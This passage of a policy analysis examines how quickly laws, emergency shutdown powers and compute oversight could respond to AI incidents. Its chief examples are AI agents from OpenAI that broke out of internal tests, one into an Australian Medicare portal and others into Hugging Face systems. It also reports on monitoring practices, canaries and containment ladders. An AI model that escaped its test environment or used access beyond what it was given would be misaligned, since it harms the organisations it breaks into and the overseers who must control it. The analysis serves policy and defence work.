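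A scheme that produces thousands of patches may therefore expose organisations that are slow to install them to more attacks at first. Leaving the flaws unpatched is worse where attackers can find them on their own, as they may have done with PHP. Releasing patches is still sensible, but they should come with automatic updates or help for those who will be slow to install them. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws covers fixes that developers had released, whether or not users had installed them.

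Some systems cannot be patched. In the PHP case, the security service VirusTotal counted more than five million internet addresses running the language, and O'Reilly said many used versions that may not receive security fixes. Other organisations could not update because their own software depended on older versions. In Cyber Daily, an executive at RunSafe Security, which sells protection for industrial and embedded systems, warned that repairs to such systems can take months or years. Even routine updates are risky, as in 2024, when a faulty one from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

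Such organisations have to isolate the old system, switch it off or watch it closely. Burke gave an example at the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Launch of Horizon 2 of the Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2026). A large transport company was breached in March 2026, but its good logs quickly showed when the intruder had entered and how far they had got, so it isolated only the affected parts. Without those records, he argued, a company has to assume that the intruder took everything.

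### Checking a model that few people can use

Restricting access also makes it harder to check the developer's claims, as Ee and Kraprayoon, who support temporary restrictions, concede. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also finds it strange that almost none of the reported flaws had patches, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

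Some of Anthropic's secrecy is reasonable, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly makes up for it with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the full description of each flaw. Once a description is public, anyone can recompute its code and check whether Anthropic has altered the text. But Anthropic did not update the public list from 22 May until late August, according to Garrity (2026), who tracks it for the security company VulnCheck. Tech Brew, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had loosened its confidentiality rules so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and the public.

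Outsiders can use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic knew about a flaw on a given date, but not that a cheaper or more widely available model would have missed it, which Schneier disputes. To test that, they need to run several models on the same code. The UK AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. That is good evidence of an advance in April, but the institute was one of the few outside bodies that Anthropic had allowed to test the model.

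## Legal speed: reporting deadlines and emergency powers

Anthropic could decide when to release Mythos Preview, but a government usually needs a law before it can make a company report an incident or switch off a model. Passing the law takes time, and its deadlines and definitions then determine how quickly officials learn of a problem.

### What developers have to report, and when

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers of advanced models to report serious incidents. For general-purpose models, the EU Act requires only that they report "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the law's maximum penalty.

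| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Similar to California's |
| Clock starts | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer learns of the incident |
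| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, any suitable authority | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
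| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's penalty is by far the largest. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million in the EU but $1 million in California, an amount it might regard as a minor expense.

Three of the four parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm (generally more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The definition is therefore mostly limited to past harm, although the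 law's preamble describes incident reports as a way for the state to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks".

### The Medicare intrusion under each law

Suppose each of these laws had applied to the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's agent got in on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

SB 53 would probably not have covered the incident. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and although the agent got around Services Australia's defences, nobody has reported that it deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would probably not have covered it either. The EU's rules are harder to apply. The incident might fit the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, though officials rated its impact as low. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes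 models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI had never released this one.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published proposals in November that would make developers report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and would cut the deadline for most reports to two days. Those rules probably would have covered the Medicare agent. The next table is based on three assumptions: each rule applied; OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August and used all the time the rule allowed; and Services Australia learned of it the same day as the regulator and again took five days to switch off the portal.

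| Rule | Would it have covered the incident? | Report due | Portal offline | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (15 days) | Probably not | 27 August | 1 September | 74 days |
| EU code (5 days) | Doubtful | 17 August | 22 August | 64 days |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | Probably not | 15 August | 20 August | 62 days |
| California's proposal (48 hours) | Probably | 14 August | 19 August | 61 days |
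| What happened | – | 10 September | 15 September | 88 days |

The assumption that Services Australia would have heard the same day is optimistic. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The law does not mention victims or foreign governments. OpenAI could have reported to California on time while the Australian portal was still open to anyone who found the flaw.

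Outsiders would also have struggled to tell whether the company had complied. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

### Why faster reporting does not fix slow discovery

Even if OpenAI had told Services Australia the moment it found the break-in, the response would have taken 59 days, because OpenAI took 54 days to find it and Services Australia took another five. If OpenAI had found the break-in after a week and then used all 15 days that SB 53 allows, the response would have taken 27 days, including the same five for Services Australia. In this case, better monitoring would have shortened the response by more than a month, even with a slack reporting deadline.

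Lawmakers have a good reason to count reporting deadlines from the discovery of an incident. If the deadline ran from the incident itself, a careful company whose monitoring missed one clever agent would break the law without knowing it. But counting from discovery gives a company some control over the date, because it can treat an odd log entry as a lead to investigate and count the incident as discovered only when the investigation ends. OpenAI's wish to finish its investigation before giving details shows how this could happen without bad faith. SB 53 partly deals with the problem by letting a developer amend its first report, so it can file a rough report early and correct it later.

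SB 53 also has one deadline that does not depend on discovery. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This rule requires developers to pass on assessments, not to look for incidents, so it would probably not have exposed the Medicare break-in. Regular mandatory searches of test records might have exposed it. If a company had to search its records every month and report the result, even when it found nothing, an incident could go unnoticed for 54 days only if a search missed it.

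Outside inspectors can also help find incidents sooner. In November, California's experts recommended that the state license independent auditors to assess models throughout development. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The experts therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

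### How long it takes to make a law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

In the Medicare case, the duty to report serious incidents had applied in Europe for more than ten months when OpenAI's agent broke in, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. The Commission gained that power ten days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

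California moved much faster. Its legislature introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. But the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the bill followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, so the state had been debating the subject for longer.

These times matter because of the adaptation buffer, estimated at 4 to 14 months for Mythos Preview. A law that took a year could be ready before a 14-month buffer ended, but only if lawmakers started when the capability first appeared. The EU's process took more than four times as long as the longest estimated buffer. Lawmakers who want a rule in place when a capability spreads have to write it before they know exactly what the capability is, so they may describe the wrong events. SB 53 was less than six months old when an agent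 broke into a foreign government's server, an incident that very likely met none of the law's definitions.

Legislatures can reduce this problem by letting officials update the details. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Medicare case suggests is too narrow.

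### Voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. This was exactly three months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. NIST had already held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants, according to ExecutiveGov.

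According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They define near misses separately. An agent that follows instructions a criminal has hidden in a web page does not cause a control incident, because the criminal instructed it. An incident can count even if nobody is hurt and the agent is not in public use, so the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins would probably both qualify.

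The practices also deal with the slow discovery that reporting deadlines leave alone. Companies should:

- define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it and the network
- plant "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, outside the area where it is supposed to stay
- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls, and that an agent's output may contain an attack on the system monitoring it
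- stop an agent automatically when it breaks out, pause similar agents, and keep the records that investigators will need
- notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target

Under the last of these, OpenAI should have told Services Australia as well as any regulator. For incidents at AI companies, this document describes a fast response better than any of the three laws does.

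It is voluntary, however, and companies face no fine for ignoring it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have already proved insufficient. He wants mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and government response capabilities in place before the next one. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major AI and cybersecurity incidents but could not regulate companies.

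Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the recommended practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in contracts, insurance and lawsuits. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a court in such a case might ask why a developer had not followed published federal advice.

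SB 53 offers a more direct route by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal guidance whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that guidance instead, but it breaks California law if it then fails to meet the guidance's standards. The October practices would probably need firm reporting deadlines before the state could designate them, but adding deadlines to guidance takes much less time than passing a statute.

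### California's proposed shutdown power

A reporting law gives officials information but no power to stop anything. On 18 September, Newsom signed an order asking experts to consider a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The order revived an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November.

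Under a California proposal, state officials could order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The company could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

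Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that officials could step in only when the developer "cannot or will not contain" the danger. The company is expected to act first, using a shutdown plan that independent evaluators have tested. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. It also reports that the experts admit how hard it is to disable models already running on other people's servers.

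The Hugging Face attack shows how little time officials might have. During the three days it lasted, neither the victim nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so California could not have ordered the right company to stop. A shutdown power would have been more useful afterwards, if the agents had continued elsewhere and OpenAI had refused to act. The company's own alarms would have to be the main defence against an attack that short.

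### When the proposals could take effect

California's proposals are not yet law. Newsom had hoped lawmakers would pass them before he left office, and warned that otherwise it would be "five, six months later", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December, then recesses until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thinks a special session before then is unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

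According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the report, and Newsom plans to issue an order in the second week of December that would let agencies begin the administrative work before the bills pass. That is a sensible way to save time, because agencies have to hire staff and write procedures whatever the bills' final wording. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

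Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns on AI risk, sets out the possible dates in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*:

- An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the Hugging Face attack.
- A law passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. If the session ended in March 2027, that would be around the end of June.
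- An urgency measure would take effect on the day the governor signed it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so this is possible, though supporters might have to weaken the bill to keep every vote.

CalMatters reports that a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately. Wiblin's account is more detailed, and the two accounts are consistent if the law also passes by a two-thirds vote.

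### Shutdown powers in Congress

The main proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

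Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Companies would report incidents to the department within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, far more than the $1 million under California's SB 53.

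The bill would probably not have covered the attack that preceded it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's dangerous behaviour, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and the main model was unreleased. The bill would not have covered the Medicare agent either, at least because that agent was not offered to others. Lawmakers may have wanted to protect safety testing, which is reasonable, but they could exempt what a model does inside a test and still cover any escape from it.

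Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus from January, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends early that month. In late November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee. If it passed, the department would then have 90 days to write the rules, so companies would not have to comply before the spring of 2027.

The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, could affect how much California's laws matter. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is now reworking it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). About two dozen House members have also formed a caucus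 to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response, but it has no power to order anything.

### Acting quickly without open-ended powers

Wiblin argues for legislating quickly because he thinks AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of designing their successors by the summer of 2027, after which capabilities might advance many times faster than now. If so, a law that arrives in 2028 may be useless. He particularly wants to keep the part of California's plan that would let the state cap how much computing power companies give to AI systems doing AI research. Becerra left that part out when he listed his priorities.

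The case for legislating soon doesn't depend on that forecast, which many people doubt. Ordinary attacks already move faster than legislatures, and Bostrom's point about preparing before a danger comes into view applies as much to legal powers as to surveillance systems. Officials without a suitable law during a crisis might do nothing or use powers written for something else.

Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worry about that second possibility. They wrote in October, before California's proposals came out, that many states define an emergency broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. Declaring one can allow a governor to suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. They note that the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and that Pennsylvania's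 voters limited declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them. Both changes came only after governors had used the powers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Cato wants emergency declarations to depend on objective triggers, such as findings by a technical body independent of the company involved. It wants a declaration to lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal to require a new vote and new evidence. It also wants a list of permitted measures that excludes the most sweeping ones.

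These demands are compatible with acting quickly. Cato also wants rules in place before an emergency, and the limits it proposes would leave officials free to act in the first hours. A narrow law on shutting down models might even reduce the danger Cato describes, since a governor with a suitable power has less excuse to use a sweeping one.

California's plan meets some of the demands by limiting officials to the least restrictive measure and ending an order when the danger passes. But the accounts of the plan mention no fixed expiry date or vote by legislators, so the officials who issued an order could apparently also decide when the danger had passed. The trigger, "serious risk of loss of human control", is also vague, since it could describe an agent copying itself across the internet or an agent that sent one unauthorised email.

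The evidence required for a shutdown should rise with its length. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a widely used model costs its customers $100 million a day and prevents $5 billion of damage if the threat is real. The shutdown is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real, multiplied by $5 billion, exceeds the cost. A one-day shutdown therefore requires a probability of more than 2 per cent, while a 14-day shutdown, which costs $1.4 billion, requires more than 28 per cent. After 50 days, the cost reaches $5 billion, and no probability would justify continuing. A threat to thousands of lives would justify a much longer shutdown.

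Officials could therefore act on fairly weak evidence for a day or two while independent evaluators examined the model, but would need much stronger evidence to continue. Cato's requirement of independent findings could apply when an order is first renewed rather than when it is issued. That would work only if the evaluators already knew the model, and Wiblin concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

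Courts are a weaker check than an automatic expiry date, because an order that expires after 14 days ends even if no judge is willing to overrule it. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the shutdown power as a violation of due process, and a judge who had to decide within hours whether a model was dangerous would probably defer to the officials. A lecture published by LawAI warns that presidents could use AI crises to justify broad powers, because American courts have tended since the Civil War to defer to the executive in emergencies.

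## Compute oversight: could a government shut down an AI system that is out of control?

California's proposed shutdown power and the federal AI Kill Switch Act concern who may order a company to halt a model. An official with such a power would still have to find the computers running the model, reach somebody who could switch them off, and check that they had stopped. Compute oversight prepares for this by tracking the chips and data centres that AI runs on and the people who use them.

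### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them, which is not true of chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the usual case for controlling AI through computing power. Outsiders can detect it, sellers can refuse to supply it, and inspectors can measure it. A handful of companies also control chip design, chip manufacture and the equipment used to make chips. A large cluster needs a huge building, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide, and it usually belongs to a well-known company.

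Many developers rent their computing power from cloud providers. The same paper describes these providers as intermediaries that could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. In an emergency, a provider would know which customer had rented which machines, and could cut off that customer's access.

The argument for compute oversight is weaker for running a model than for training one. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run an out-of-control system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

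### What a government would need

To stop a system quickly, a government would have to be able to do four things:

- Locate the hardware. Officials need to know which buildings hold the relevant chips.
- Identify the customer. The owner of the building, the company renting the machines and the developer of the model may be three different organisations.
- Reach an operator at any hour. OpenAI's night-time email to Services Australia sat unread for more than a day, and a shutdown request could meet the same fate.
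- Order the shutdown and confirm it. A building's electricity use falls when its machines stop, but a meter does not show whose machines stopped.

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why identifying the customer is hard. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines, so calling the developer would not help an official.

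*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide register of computing power, records of who has held each chip, checks on buyers and checks on where chips are after sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further, arguing that governments could be confident nobody was secretly developing dangerous AI if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that these were being used for something else. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that existing policies assume such controls are technically feasible without showing that they are.

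### The United States watches chips abroad more closely than at home

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general reporting requirement seems to have replaced it.

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. The options under the Chip Security Act include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, relaying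 MIT Technology Review). Nvidia did not put this in writing. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The Chip Security Act would do little to help with an emergency shutdown inside the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version covers chips that companies export to a foreign country or move within one, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Inspections are optional, and Rehman objects that "periodic" visits give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

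The United States also requires checks on the customers of foreign data centres. A Commerce Department rule issued in November requires a licence to export advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The limit is the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers come from those countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A January rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, had already made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening remote users.

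The November rule may face a legal challenge. The department had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and it had backed a bill to extend its authority. That bill has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

These rules are meant to keep Chinese companies away from American chips. They reveal who owns a customer but not what the customer is running, so an American firm that had lost control of an agent would pass every check. Wider checks raise privacy concerns. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any who might be training large models useful for cyberattacks. The civil liberties group CDT objected in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* that this would force providers to disclose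 information that federal privacy law protects.

### Whether American officials could cut the power

Officials have one way to reach data centres quickly. During a winter storm in early 2026, the energy secretary authorised two grid operators and a power company to tell data centres and other large users to switch to their backup generators, according to Fortune's *over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). But the purpose was to free electricity for other customers while the data centres kept running.

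Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, on which each step is generally costlier and less precise than the last:

1. The developer or the company using the model detects the problem.
2. They or a cloud provider cut the system's network access and revoke its credentials.
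3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the building's computers.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the site.
6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity.

The early steps depend on companies being willing and able to act. If an operator refuses or nobody can reach it, a court order could resolve this, but getting one takes time. Disconnecting a site from the network requires contacting many private network companies and relying on laws that are untested or unsuited to the purpose. Cutting grid power may not shut a site down, since in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

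Cutting off grid power may become an even less effective way to shut down an AI system, because a utility cannot disconnect a data centre that generates its own electricity. Under a law that Trump signed on 3 December, new data centres must plan either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

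Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a crisis that threatened civilisation. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU has better information about data centres on its own territory. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their location, operator and energy use. This would cover a cluster of the size the American rule targets, because 750 H100 chips can draw up to 700 watts each, or 525 kilowatts in total. The EU designed the reports for energy policy, and they do not identify the data centres' customers.

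The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires cloud and data-centre companies to give national authorities up-to-date contact details, which help only if someone responds, and to warn them of significant incidents within 24 hours. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but other people may be running the model on machines the developer doesn't control. The EU appears to have no counterpart to the American customer checks or chip tracking. If the Chip Security Act passes, American officials might know more than European officials about where some chips in Europe are.

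In September Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers for ministers to switch off dangerous AI systems and shut down data centres. Britain has far less AI computing power than the United States and relies heavily on foreign providers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but warned that foreign companies would still hold an effective kill switch over Britain's infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this warning because he sells a domestic alternative.

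Richardson, Yi and Nie (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that building a data centre locally does not guarantee a country control over it if a foreign company runs it. They call their figures an initial estimate. The US government might be able to use American companies that run data centres abroad to enforce its rules on chips that have already been exported.

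A British shutdown power could close a data centre in Britain but could not stop a model running in Virginia. The British government would have to ask the operator or the American government to do that. Countries with even less hardware would depend almost entirely on such requests. In the Medicare case, Australian officials contained the problem by closing their own portal, and a country in this position can often switch off only its own systems.

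### Classes of containment

A government that could find and stop the hardware would still have to decide how much of it to switch off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for that decision. It uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

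He distinguishes accidental loss of control, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset. For an adversarial system he recommends escalation: officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

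| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one data centre | Automatic cut-offs and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and controls on computing power | Closing clusters or cloud regions, and cutting networks |
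| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutting down power and industry, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher models AI circuit breakers on those of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors, which shut down when readings leave a safe range. He thinks AI circuit breakers could be introduced now with little political difficulty. A trigger is harder to define for AI than for an exchange, which can use a price index, because there is no agreed measure of "out of control". A breaker in one company's data centre could rely on that company's own alarms. A national one would need a trigger that companies, regulators and courts all accepted, and he considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do great damage.

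He proposes that officials move to a higher class when the incident's damage is of roughly the same order as the damage that class would cause. He also expects few incidents to call for a response between one data centre and a much wider one. Officials might therefore have to choose between a measure that causes little disruption but is too weak and one that disrupts a whole country.

### Surviving a shutdown

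One of the two kinds of preparation Gruetzemacher recommends would keep containment possible, however capable AI becomes. For example, large power plants would keep physical off switches that nobody could override through a computer network, and restarting a plant would take two people on site. Autonomous robots would stop working unless human-controlled systems regularly renewed their authorisation.

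A government can also prepare society to survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food supplies, medicines, backup power and plans for keeping the government working. These preparations could affect whether officials dare to act at all. A minister who expects hospitals to fail may wait for more proof, while one who knows that they have fuel, paper records and a month's supply of medicine can act sooner.

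An invented example shows how much sooner officials might act if hospitals and banks had better backups. Suppose that closing a group of data centres for a day costs $2 billion and, if the threat is real, prevents $20 billion of damage. Closing them is worthwhile if officials think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. If better backups cut the cost to $500 million, a 2.5 per cent chance is enough. Now suppose that officials first put the chance at 1 per cent and that new evidence doubles their estimate every hour. They would act after about 3.3 hours without the backups and 1.3 hours with them, even with no improvement in detection.

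Less disruptive shutdowns would also tempt officials to order them on weaker grounds, so safeguards on emergency powers would matter more. They would save time only where a person makes the decision, since an automatic breaker trips as soon as its conditions are met.

Gruetzemacher calls these preparations politically easier than slowing AI development, which is plausible for better locks and switches but less so for national stockpiles. He acknowledges that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and he doubts that government plans would cope with a nationwide crisis. Still, other researchers also see a need for preparation. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), made societal resilience a separate area of work because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone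 was not enough.

His framework leaves out detection and verification, though he considers both crucial. It also contains no measurements of how long each class of containment would take or what it would cost. In the Medicare case, most of the response time passed before officials appear to have known there was something to contain.

### What past outages suggest about the cost

Accidental outages give a rough idea of what a sudden shutdown would cost. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion in direct losses. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia interrupted services around the world, including those of some British banks, for much of a day.

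These figures and events probably understate the cost of containing a dangerous system. Engineers restore service as fast as they can after an accident, but after a deliberate shutdown they would have to wait until the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting the measures too early would leave everyone in the same position as before the shutdown.

Businesses are also starting to depend on the AI models themselves. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that withdrawing a model could disrupt work overnight. According to the article, smaller companies are more likely to rely on a few leading models and less likely to have alternatives.

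Officials could avoid some of this harm by shutting down only the machines they need to. A cloud provider can stop one customer's machines without closing the whole region, and AI chips usually sit in different servers from those that hold hospital records or process payments. But officials would need to know beforehand which essential services depend on which sites and models. A register of these dependencies would be a smaller task than tracking every chip in the world, and it would also help with ordinary outages.

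### Small and scattered systems

Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down AI in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". The article suggests that shutting it down globally might mean shutting down the internet. Between those extremes, the difficulty depends on how much hardware the system needs and how many owners that hardware has.

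Compute oversight works best for the newest and largest models, which need expensive chips that a cloud provider or regulator can find. It works less well once open-weight models with the same abilities can run on small, privately owned servers, which may have no provider for officials to contact. Lowering the reporting threshold from 750 chips to 8 would cover many more of these servers, but it would also put universities, hospitals and small companies under supervision, and officials would have far more records to search in an emergency.

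## Public-health capacity and AI-assisted biological attacks

Once someone has released a disease with an AI model's help, switching off the model does not stop the outbreak. The harm then depends on how quickly doctors notice it and health workers contain it. There is much less evidence on how much AI improves an attacker's chances than on how quickly health authorities respond. Researchers have run one large laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices, whereas health authorities have timed their responses to more than 2,000 outbreaks and similar events, most or all of them natural.

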